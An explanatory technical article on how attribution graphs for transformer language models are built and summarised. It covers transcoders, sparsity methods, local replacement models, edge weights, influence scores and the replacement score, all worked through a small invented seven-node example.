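# Attribution graphs in transformer interpretability: what active-feature counts, edge density and thresholds measure

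## Transformers, sparse features and replacement models

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced one token on one prompt. Its nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt, for concepts, called features, that become active inside the model along the way, and for candidate outputs. Its edges are arrows, each with a number for how strongly one node raised or lowered the value of another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain neural networks from their internal computations, draw these graphs to find the steps between a question and an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which gave the graphs their present form, reports millions of edges even for short prompts, and hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain after a graph is cut down for viewing. Nobody can compare a thousand graphs of that size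 by eye, so people summarise them by how many features were active, how dense the connections are, and what share of the output the graph accounts for. Those numbers depend on choices made before the graph is drawn, starting with what to count as a unit.

### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It first maps each token to a vector, the token's embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts: an attention sublayer and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update for token position $t$ in layer $l$ as

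$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\!\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\!\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

The sum in the first line runs over attention heads. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, called its attention pattern, and uses them to bring in a weighted mix of information from those positions. Only heads move information between positions. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number to get its neuron activations, and multiplies those by a second matrix.

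Both sublayers add their output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. This running sum is called the residual stream, and it makes attribution possible because a sum can be divided among its terms. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by one more matrix to obtain the logits, a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a final function converts these into probabilities. Each sublayer takes as input the residual stream rescaled by a normalisation denominator, which the model computes from the stream itself.

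### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons in language models often fire on unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret as units of a graph, though they are an obvious choice because they are already part of the model and anyone can look up which texts activate them. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studies polysemanticity in very small artificial networks, describes neurons in the first MLP layer of transformers as often extremely polysemantic. It also notes that real networks commonly have both interpretable and uninterpretable neurons in the same layer.

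The usual explanation is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If a model gives each concept its own direction, and any one text involves only a few concepts, the overlaps rarely cause much interference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, states the hypothesis as $m \gg d$ for $m$ features in $d$ dimensions, and treats superposition as something that permissive architectures allow and a different design might prevent. In a model that works this way, each concept is spread across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts, so researchers look for the directions instead of interpreting neurons one by one.

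### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that expresses one of the model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many directions at once. The directions, called features, often correspond to concepts a person can name.

SAEs are limited for tracing computation because they break up what the model represents at one point but don't break up the MLPs between points. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature for Polish surnames just before an MLP. An experiment on one prompt may show that this feature helps to activate another just after the MLP. But the influence passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the surname feature may have no such effect on another prompt, and the experiment's result holds only for the input tested.

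A transcoder replaces the MLP itself. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output, through a layer that is much wider than the original and mostly inactive:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. A feature in layer 3 adds a multiple of its decoder vector to the residual stream, and a feature in layer 7 at the same token takes the dot product of the residual stream with its encoder vector. Apart from the normalisation, the direct path between them is linear, so the strength of the link is the dot product of two fixed vectors, scaled by the earlier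 feature's activation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that this simplification holds inside the replacement model, and that its usefulness also depends on how well the replacement model approximates the original.

Transcoders seem to do about as well as SAEs despite the change of objective. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random transcoder features and 50 SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to favor either method at that sample size. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the two in an image generator and reports that transcoders matched or modestly beat SAEs at equal sparsity in all six configurations.

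Dunefsky's transcoders are per-layer transcoders (PLTs): one for each MLP, contributing to that MLP's output alone. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features also take their input at one layer, but they have a separate decoder vector for every later MLP. If $a^{\ell'}$ are the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

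$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A PLT keeps only the term $\ell' = \ell$. A CLT includes the extra terms because models often amplify the same concept over many layers. A PLT needs a new feature for that concept each time, while a CLT can use one. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of length seven in the PLT graph made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed the chain into features at layer 1.

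CLTs have more decoder weights than PLTs, by a factor of about half the number of layers, and their simpler graphs may omit real steps. In the same example, the PLT graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, but the CLT graph did not. If the original model does work by such back-and-forth, the CLT graph is less faithful to it. On accuracy, Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs beat PLTs on all their measures of dictionary quality, whereas *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that the two behave very similarly when they replace the MLPs of an image classifier.

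### Two ways to force sparsity

Someone has to decide how many features may be active at once, and there are two common ways to do it.

The first is a threshold with a penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced SAEs with the JumpReLU activation function, which gives each feature $i$ its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. Below the threshold the feature is off, and above it the value passes through unchanged:

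$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = z\,H(z-\theta)$$

Here $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active feature. The derivative that Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculate for the thresholds shows that training raises a threshold when the features just above it improve the reconstruction by less than $\lambda$, and lowers it when they improve it by more. The number of active features therefore depends on how many each token needs, and the choice of $\lambda$ sets the general level. Ameisen and colleagues pair JumpReLU with a slightly different penalty, a tanh function of each activation, which levels off for strongly active features and so behaves roughly like a count.

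Instead of using the penalty, TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). A set of TopK transcoders therefore has at most $k$ active features per layer and token. Gao and colleagues observe that the $k$ largest values are almost always positive for reasonable choices of $k$, so nearly every token has the full $k$ active features in each layer, however easy or hard the text. With $k = 64$ in each of 26 layers, for instance, the maximum is 1,664 features per token, and most tokens will be at or near it. Interpreting a feature count therefore requires knowing which of the two methods produced it.

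The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active per token. It covers one layer for a single transcoder but the whole stack for a cross-layer dictionary, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Reconstruction error is the squared distance between the true output and the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always predicting the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, an L0 of 88 and a normalised error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a CLT with 30 million features had an L0 of 235 and a normalised error of 21.7%.

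Both L0 values depend on the researchers' choices as well as on the language model. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for values in the low hundreds because graphs in that range looked interpretable in their interface, and for Haiku they raised the penalty with dictionary size because L0 would otherwise have increased. Good scores on both measures also don't guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every vector perfectly by holding an entry for each one, but would explain nothing.

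### The replacement model and the local replacement model

With transcoders for every layer, one can build a replacement model, which runs on the transcoders' reconstructions instead of the MLPs. Attention works as usual, and each layer receives the output of the altered layers before it, so small errors compound. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. To exclude trivial cases, they used only prompts that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the 10-million-feature CLT, the tokens matched on 50% of these prompts. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the company Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on the much smaller GPT-2 Small and reached 59% token accuracy at an L0 of 79.

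A replacement model whose output differs from the original's about half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Attribution graphs therefore describe a local replacement model instead, which researchers build for each prompt. They run the original model once and record the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators, and the reconstruction error, $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, at every layer and token. Then they hold the patterns and denominators fixed and add the recorded errors back as constants.

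On that prompt, the result matches the original model exactly. The first layer receives the same input as in the original, so its features activate as they did in the recorded run, and the reconstruction plus its error equals the true MLP output by definition. The next layer therefore also receives the true input, and the same argument applies at each layer up to the logits. The match would be exact even with a transcoder that always output zero, because the error terms would then supply the entire MLP output. Exact agreement is thus no evidence that the features explain anything. To judge that, one has to check how much of the computation runs through features and how much through errors.

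The local replacement model matches the original model only on the prompt it was built for. If someone changes the input or switches off a feature, the original model recomputes its attention and normalisation, while the local replacement model keeps using the recorded values. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which is close to a function near one point and less accurate further away.

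### Nodes, edges and paths

After this rewriting, the model is a large network whose only nonlinearities are the features' own thresholds, and the attribution graph shows this network. Each node is an active feature at a given token position, the embedding of an input token, an error term, or a candidate output token (a logit node). A directed edge runs from a source node to a target node, and its weight is the direct linear effect of the source on the target, which can be positive or negative. A path follows edges in their direction from node to node, and its length is the number of edges in it.

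In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the token "Digital" leads to features for the word, which lead to features that promote a D in the right place. Those lead to a feature for saying "DAG" and to the output. "Analytics" and "Group" have parallel paths. The number of steps depends on both the transcoder and the model. For one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 edges long with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

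### How the method developed

In June 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues developed the basis for attribution graphs, working with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They worked backwards from a chosen feature, kept the strongest contributors at each step, and joined the resulting paths into a subgraph. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues added cross-layer features, error nodes and pruning based on the whole graph, and applied the method to a commercial model.

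Their transcoders were for Anthropic's own models, and outside researchers could do little with the method until May 2025, when the company released an open library, circuit-tracer. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate a graph in the browser. In *circuit-tracer* (2025), Hanna, Piotrowski and their two mentors report that the library supports models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. Neuronpedia has since announced that the library also accepts TopK transcoders, so the same software can now build graphs using either method of forcing sparsity.

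Which units to use in attribution graphs is again in question. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features are close copies of single MLP neurons, with encoder and decoder directions that nearly match the neuron's weights. These features are a small part of the dictionary but account for roughly half of all activations in late layers. In the last third of the layers, they make up at least 40% of attribution graph nodes for all but one of the transcoders. The few most active neurons, corrected by one trained linear map, reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did but reconstructed the MLP outputs worse.

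Neurons are still not the natural unit everywhere, because they are about as readable as transcoder features only at their strongest activations, and they miss fine-grained concepts. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron almost never did. But transcoder features without a matching neuron mostly fail to reappear when training starts from a different random seed, which is a bigger problem for anyone who counts features. In dictionaries of 32,000 features, those with a close match in a second training run accounted for 29.6% of activations, and in dictionaries of a million, for 13.7%. Two teams that train transcoders on the same model with the same settings may well report similar totals, but most of the features they count will be different.

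## How the nodes and edges of a graph are computed

Software builds the graph from the prompt's local replacement model, which holds attention patterns, normalisation denominators and errors fixed at their recorded values. It works backwards from the output, one node at a time, and calculates how much every earlier node contributed to that node.

### The four kinds of node

Every prompt token gets an embedding node, and a feature that fires on three tokens gets three nodes. Inactive features get none, although researchers can add one by hand if they suspect its suppression mattered.

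Each error node holds the part of an MLP's output that the transcoders failed to reconstruct at one layer and token. The 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so a ten-token prompt gives 170 error nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges because the missing vector enters the residual stream and affects later layers. They have no incoming edges because the local replacement model treats each error as a recorded constant, so the graph doesn't explain where the error came from.

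Tracing back from every token in the vocabulary would be wasteful, so Ameisen and colleagues create logit nodes only for the most probable next tokens, adding them until they cover 95% of the probability or there are ten. They describe the 95% threshold as arbitrary, and fewer than three tokens were enough to reach it in the cases they studied. For the acronym prompt, the model gives "DAG" a probability of 0.992, so one logit node is enough. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it gives "basketball" only 65%, so the graph also includes other candidates, such as "football". If the top ten tokens covered only half of the probability on an open-ended prompt, the graph would describe only that half.

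The circuit-tracer library applies the same rule by default. Hanna and colleagues also let users trace back from a function of several logits, such as the difference between two. A graph for "basketball" minus "football" is narrower in scope, because the effects of a feature that raises both logits equally, such as one for sport in general, cancel out.

### The weight of an edge

Edges start at embedding, error and feature nodes and end at feature and logit nodes. Between a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the weight is

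$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt, and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much the target's pre-activation changes per unit of the source's activation. A feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with its input, before the activation function applies. If the source's activation is 4 and $w_{s\to t}$ is 1.5, the edge weight is $4 \times 1.5 = 6$.

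For a source at layer $\ell_s$ and token position $c_s$, and a target at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$, Ameisen and colleagues expand $w$ as

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},\,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\,\ell\,\to\, c_t,\,\ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The first factor in each term of the sum is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$, the direction the source adds to the residual stream at that layer. The middle factor is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's location carries over to the target's location. The last factor is the target's encoder vector, the direction the target responds to.

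A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives of one vector with respect to another. In an unmodified transformer, a small change at layer 3 reaches layer 7 partly by altering attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs, and the Jacobian would mix all of these. The triangle indicates that the software holds all three constant. Only two routes remain open, the residual stream itself and the heads' fixed patterns, and both are linear. The Jacobian is then a sum over every path $p$ from source to target:

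$$J^{\blacktriangledown} = \sum_{p}\, \prod_{i} \pi_i$$

Each $\pi_i$ is one step, from one layer to the next. If the step stays in the residual stream, $\pi_i$ is the identity matrix and nothing changes. If it goes through attention head $h$, then $\pi_i$ is the recorded attention weight between the two positions multiplied by the head's output-value matrix, $OV_h$, a fixed matrix that determines what the head does to the information it moves. (The recorded normalisation denominators enter as constant scale factors, which the formula leaves out.)

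The MLP outputs are constants, so no path passes through another feature, and each edge is a direct effect. If feature A acts on feature C through feature B, the graph shows an edge from A to B and another from B to C. An edge from A to C covers only the part of A's effect on C that does not pass through another feature.

When both features are at the same token, the residual-stream path contributes the dot product of their decoder and encoder vectors to the edge. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight, and it is the same on every prompt. Paths through attention depend on where the heads attended on a given prompt, so two features can have the same activations on two prompts but a different edge between them. When the features are at different tokens, the whole edge comes from attention.

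The sum over $\ell$ is needed because a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers. For example, a feature in layer 3 may contribute to the MLP outputs of layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 before a target in layer 7 takes its input, and one edge combines all four contributions. With per-layer transcoders, the sum has only one term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this shorter form for a version of Google's Gemma 3 that accepts images as well as text.

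Embedding and error nodes have no activation to multiply by. Their edges use the vector itself, which is the token's embedding or the recorded reconstruction error:

$$A_{s\to t} = v_{\text{out},\,s}^{T}\; J^{\blacktriangledown}\; v_{\text{in},\,t}$$

For a feature target, $v_{\text{in}}$ is again the encoder vector. For a logit target, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the token's unembedding vector (its column of the final matrix) minus the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the subtraction removes a quantity that doesn't affect the output. An edge into "basketball" then measures how much the source raises that logit relative to the average logit.

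Notation varies between papers, so comparing edge weights requires checking whether they include the activation $a_s$. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) and *CLT-Forge* (2026) both give the product of decoder, Jacobian and encoder without $a_s$. However, both index the decoder vector by token position, which a fixed vector would not need, so the vector probably already includes the activation.

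Some attribution graphs define edges differently. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which studies what reasoning training changed in a model, keeps the base model's MLPs and lets attribution pass through them, so its edges include indirect effects. Their weights are therefore not comparable with those defined here.

### One backward pass per target

A short prompt can have hundreds of thousands of edges, and evaluating the formula separately for each would be slow. But the product of the Jacobian and the target's encoder vector depends only on the source's layer and position, not on the specific source feature. Software can therefore compute it for all layers and positions at once with a backward pass, the routine used in training to compute derivatives.

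In the procedure Hanna and Ameisen describe, the software takes the dot product of a target's encoder vector with the residual stream at the target's location. It then runs a backward pass from that number without differentiating through the frozen parts, which produces a gradient vector at every earlier layer and position. The dot product of each source's output vector with the gradient at the source's location gives the edge from that source to the target. The software repeats this for every feature and logit it is meant to trace.

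The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of targets, and most of it goes to the backward passes. As Hanna and colleagues recount, one early approach set each active feature to zero in turn and ran the model again, which took one forward pass per feature and gave only that feature's total effect on performance. Faster methods approximated these effects with gradients but were less accurate. With the nonlinearities frozen, one backward pass gives all the incoming edges of a node, and the values are exact for the local replacement model. For Qwen-3, a family of open models, Hanna and Ameisen report times from seconds at 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two at 14 billion.

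### A feature as the sum of its inputs

The input to any feature is a sum of token embeddings, feature outputs and errors, carried forward by the residual stream and the frozen heads. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products. The pre-activation $h_t$ of a feature is therefore the sum of its incoming edges,

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s\to t}$$

where $s$ runs over all nodes at earlier layers and at the same or earlier token positions. ReLU and JumpReLU both pass a value through unchanged once it is high enough, so for an active feature the sum is also its activation.

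This section and later ones use a small invented graph as an example. It has seven nodes: two tokens (E1 and E2), one error node (R), three features (F1, F2 and F3) and one logit (Y). R comes from the first MLP layer, F1 and F2 from the second, and F3 from the third. All four are at the second token, and each feature has an activation of 4.

| Target | Incoming edges | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | E1 +3, E2 +1 | 4 |
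| F2 | E2 +3, R +1 | 4 |
| F3 | F1 +6, F2 −2 | 4 |
| Y | F3 +8, F1 +1, R +1 | 10 |

The edge from F1 to F3 is 4 × 1.5 = 6, and the edge from F2 to F3 is 4 × (−0.5) = −2, so F2 reduces F3 from 6 to 4. The edge from E1 to F1 must pass through an attention head because the two are at different tokens.

*Circuit Tracing* describes a node's pre-activation as the sum of its incoming edges, but its printed formula mistakenly adds up the weights $w$. In the example, F3's weights of 1.5 and −0.5 add up to 1, while its edge weights of 6 and −2 give the correct pre-activation of 4.

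The transcoders of Hanna and Ameisen have bias terms, which are constants that the encoder and decoder add regardless of the input. No node represents these constants, so for these transcoders a node's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation minus a fixed amount.

### What "linear" does and does not promise

Because of linearity, each feature's inputs fully account for its value on this prompt. For example, F3 has an activation of 4, and the contributions from its inputs add up to 4. But linearity is guaranteed only for pre-activations, before each feature's threshold is applied, so the edges are less reliable for predicting what would happen if something changed.

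Switching off F1 in the example would lower Y from 10 to 1 in the local replacement model. Y would lose the 1 that F1 contributes directly and the 8 that F3 contributes, because F3 depends on F1 and would fall from 4 to 0. Counting only the direct edge from F1 to Y would give a loss of 1. Treating every relation as linear would give a loss of 13, because F3 would lose 6 and drop to −2, and each unit of F3 adds 2 to Y. The model does not reach that figure because F3 cannot go below zero. Switching off F2, which has no edge to Y, would raise F3 to 6 and Y to 14.

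JumpReLU makes the change more abrupt because a feature's activation drops to zero when its pre-activation falls below a learned threshold. If F3 had a threshold of 3, a fall in its pre-activation from 4 to 2.9 would reduce its activation from 4 to 0. A change elsewhere could also activate a feature that was inactive on the original prompt and therefore has no node in the graph.

In a TopK transcoder, whether a feature is active depends on the values of the other features at the same layer and token, but no edges connect features in the same layer. A TopK feature's incoming edges therefore account for its value but not for whether it is among the top $k$.

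The graph also omits changes to attention. An edge includes the information that a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended there. This matters most when the model's output depends mainly on attention.

### Raw size and the cap on feature nodes

The seven-node example has nine of the 17 edges that the order of layers and tokens allows. In a real graph before pruning, nearly all the allowed edges exist, because an edge's weight comes from products of long vectors, and these products are almost never exactly zero. Ameisen and colleagues observe that features sharing one residual stream will all have some connection. Most of these connections are weak. In the acronym graph, Ameisen and colleagues show dozens of inputs to a feature that promotes tokens beginning with "DA". The strongest are a feature for the word "digital" at 0.098, one for "analyses" at 0.083, and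 an error node at 0.071. Several inputs are slightly negative.

The number of edges rises roughly with the square of the number of nodes. In Ameisen and colleagues' work, on the order of a hundred features are active per token. If these are spread evenly over 17 layers, a ten-token prompt has about 1,000 feature nodes and 300,000 edges, and a twenty-token prompt has about 2,000 feature nodes and 1.2 million edges.

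For this reason, circuit-tracer limits how many features it traces back from. The library's documentation page on PyPI, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a default maximum of 7,500 feature nodes and a batch size of 256 for the backward passes. A graph at that limit takes about 30 batches, and the table of weights between its features alone has about 56 million entries.

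The prompt length at which a graph reaches the cap of 7,500 feature nodes depends on the transcoders. With a hundred active features per token, it takes 75 tokens. With TopK transcoders that allow 1,664 per token, five tokens can be enough. The stored graphs of longer prompts still have 7,500 feature nodes, so their node count no longer measures how many features were active.

Choosing which 7,500 to keep is hard because the best measure of a node's importance is its influence on the output through all paths, and computing that requires the graph itself. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build the graph adaptively. They first trace back from the logit nodes, which gives a provisional influence score for each feature that feeds them directly. They then trace the highest-scoring features, whose incoming edges reveal further features and change the scores. These estimates count features not yet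 traced as errors. The process repeats until it has covered a set number of nodes. Hanna and Ameisen also recompute influence at intervals while the graph grows, and justify the cap by arguing that the remaining nodes are unlikely to be important.

Suppose the seven-node example has a budget of two features. Tracing back from Y finds F3 at +8 and F1 at +1, so the software selects F3 first. The inputs to F3 are F1 at +6 and F2 at −2, and F1 takes the second place. F2 is not selected, so its incoming edges from E2 and R are not traced. If the software then drops F2 from the graph, the only remaining input to F3 is +6, although F3's activation is 4. The edges into a node add up exactly to its value only when every active feature is present, so in a graph that has reached the cap, they may add up to more or less.

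The way a graph is built can also limit its size. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, using the backward search of Dunefsky and colleagues from the final logits. The nodes are input tokens, active features and logits, with no error nodes. The search leaves out weak connections, so the graph is sparse even before a pruning threshold is applied.

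## Influence scores and how much of the output a graph explains

A node's influence score counts both its direct and indirect effects on the output. An edge weight measures only one direct effect, so it cannot rank nodes by how much they matter to the answer. In the seven-node example, F2 has no edge to the logit Y but affects Y through F3. Software uses influence scores to choose which features to trace and which to prune, and the usual measures of how much a graph explains also depend on them.

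### From edge weights to shares

Ameisen and colleagues start from the table of edge weights, with one row per target and one column per source. They take the absolute value of each weight and divide each row by its sum:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{u}|A_{u\to t}|}$$

The symbol with an arrow is the edge weight, as before, and $A_{ts}$, without an arrow, is the share of target $t$'s input that comes from source $s$, calculated from absolute values. For example, F3 receives +6 from F1 and −2 from F2. The absolute values add up to 8, so F1's share is 0.75 and F2's is 0.25.

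| Target | Shares of its input |
|---|---|
| F1 | E1 0.75, E2 0.25 |
| F2 | E2 0.75, R 0.25 |
| F3 | F1 0.75, F2 0.25 |
| Y | F3 0.8, F1 0.1, R 0.1 |

Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so their rows contain only zeros.

### Adding up every path

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The path from E1 through F1 and F3 to Y has strength 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.45, so 45% of Y's input traces back along that route.

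Matrix multiplication does this for all pairs of nodes at once. The entry of $A^2$ for target $t$ and source $s$ is $\sum_m A_{tm}A_{ms}$, the total strength of all two-edge paths from $s$ to $t$. $A^3$ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. Adding the powers gives the indirect influence matrix:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

$I$ is the identity matrix. For an attribution graph, the series has a finite number of nonzero terms, because every edge between features runs from an earlier layer to a later one and so no path can return to a node. The longest possible path in the 18-layer model, which has 17 MLP layers, goes from a token through one feature in each of those layers to a logit. This path has 18 edges, so $A^{19}$ and all higher powers are zero. In the seven-node example, the longest path has three edges, so $A^4$ is zero.

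If $A^{K+1} = 0$, then multiplying $(I - A)$ by $(I + A + \cdots + A^K)$ cancels every term except $I$, so the sum is the inverse of $(I - A)$. The closed form is therefore $(I - A)^{-1} - I$, where subtracting $I$ removes the length-zero path from each node to itself. A graph with cycles would need a separate argument that the sum converges.

The last step reduces $B$ to one number per node. Ameisen and colleagues average the rows of $B$ that belong to logit nodes, and weight each row by the probability $p_t$ of its token:

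$$\text{influence}(s) = \frac{\sum_{t} p_t\, B_{ts}}{\sum_{t} p_t}$$

Suppose a graph has two logit nodes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and a feature has an influence of 0.5 on the more likely token and 0.1 on the other. The feature's score is (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.4.

The pseudocode for this in *Circuit Tracing* multiplies $B$ by the logit weights in the wrong order. That product selects the columns in which logits are sources, which are all zero because logits have no outgoing edges. The pseudocode also leaves out the division by total probability, but this doesn't affect the ranking because the division rescales every score equally.

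The example has only one logit, so its weight is 1. The quickest way to calculate the scores by hand is to work backwards from the logit. A node's score is the sum, over its targets, of the target's score times the node's share of that target's input.

| Node | Calculation | Influence score |
|---|---|---|
| F3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| F1 | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.7 |
| E1 | 0.7 × 0.75 | 0.525 |
| E2 | 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 | 0.325 |
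| F2 | 0.8 × 0.25 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.25 | 0.15 |

F1's direct edge to Y supplies only 0.1 of its score of 0.7. The rest comes through F3, so a score that counted only direct edges would miss most of F1's influence on Y.

### What the score leaves out

F2 inhibits F3, and switching F2 off would raise Y from 10 to 14. F2 still scores 0.2, the same as it would if its edge to F3 were +2, because taking absolute values removes the sign. A high influence score therefore means that a node is involved in producing the logit, but doesn't show whether the node raises or lowers it.

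The score also adds up effects that cancel in the model. A feature that raises a logit by 5 directly and lowers it by 5 through another feature has no net effect, but the score counts both routes. Similarly, if F3 received +60 and −56 instead of +6 and −2, its activation would still be 4, but F2's share of F3's input would rise from 0.25 to 0.48.

Using absolute values keeps each input's share of a node's total between 0 and 1, so the products of shares along a path remain fractions of the output. If signs were kept, the inputs could nearly cancel, and dividing by their small total would produce very large shares. For example, inputs of +100 and −99 sum to 1, so their shares would be 100 and −99.

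Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative weights to zero before normalising. F1 then supplies all of F3's input. F2 drops from 0.2 to 0, F1 rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and the error node R falls from 0.15 to 0.1 because the route from R through F2 is gone. Their pseudocode uses absolute values, but either version can be called "influence". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which groups features into labelled concepts, defines influence in its glossary as a signed contribution, though it cites the procedure of Ameisen and colleagues as its source. A claim that a group of features carries 30% of the influence could therefore refer to absolute values, positive weights only, or signed contributions.

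Influence scores also do not measure what an intervention would do. In the local replacement model, switching off F1 removes nine tenths of Y, but F1 scores 0.7 because the score does not account for the threshold that stops F3 at zero. Experiments are needed to determine whether influence predicts the effect of switching off features in the original model.

### Why the scores add up to more than 1

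The six scores in the example are built from shares, but they sum to 2.7 because each path adds its strength to the score of every node it crosses. For example, the path from E1 through F1 and F3 has strength 0.45, and it adds 0.45 to the score of each of these three nodes.

The starting points alone do sum to 1. Every path that one follows back from Y ends at a token or an error node, and E1, E2 and R have scores of 0.525, 0.325 and 0.15. A path with $k$ edges crosses $k$ nodes before it reaches the logit, so the sum of all scores is the average path length, with each path weighted by its strength. In the example, paths of three edges have a combined strength of 0.8, paths of two edges 0.1, and the single edge from R to Y 0.1:

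$$3 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.1 = 2.7$$

A node's percentage of total influence is therefore its share of 2.7 in this graph, and the total varies between graphs. F3's score of 0.8 is only 30% of the total here. The difference between score and percentage matters for pruning, which uses cumulative percentages.

Ameisen and colleagues measure a graph's complexity by path length, since shorter paths give a reader fewer links to interpret. They count only paths that begin at a token. They sum the powers of $A$ up to $A^{\ell}$, take the entries that link tokens to the logit, and divide by the total influence of the tokens. The result is the fraction of token influence that reaches the logit within $\ell$ edges. In the example, this fraction is 0 for one edge, 0.12 for two and 1 for three, so the average path length is 2.88. This is higher than 2.7 because it leaves out the short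 paths from R.

### The replacement score

Error nodes are where an explanation stops. A path that leads back to a token gives a reader an account of how the prompt produced the output, while a path that leads back to an error node ends in a vector nobody can interpret. The replacement score is the share of end-to-end influence that starts at tokens:

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} \text{influence}}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} \text{influence} + \sum_{\text{errors}} \text{influence}}$$

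For the example, the score is 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15) = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may fail to capture important mechanisms when a large proportion of the flow comes from error nodes. The score measures that proportion, which can't be checked from the local replacement model's exact match with the original.

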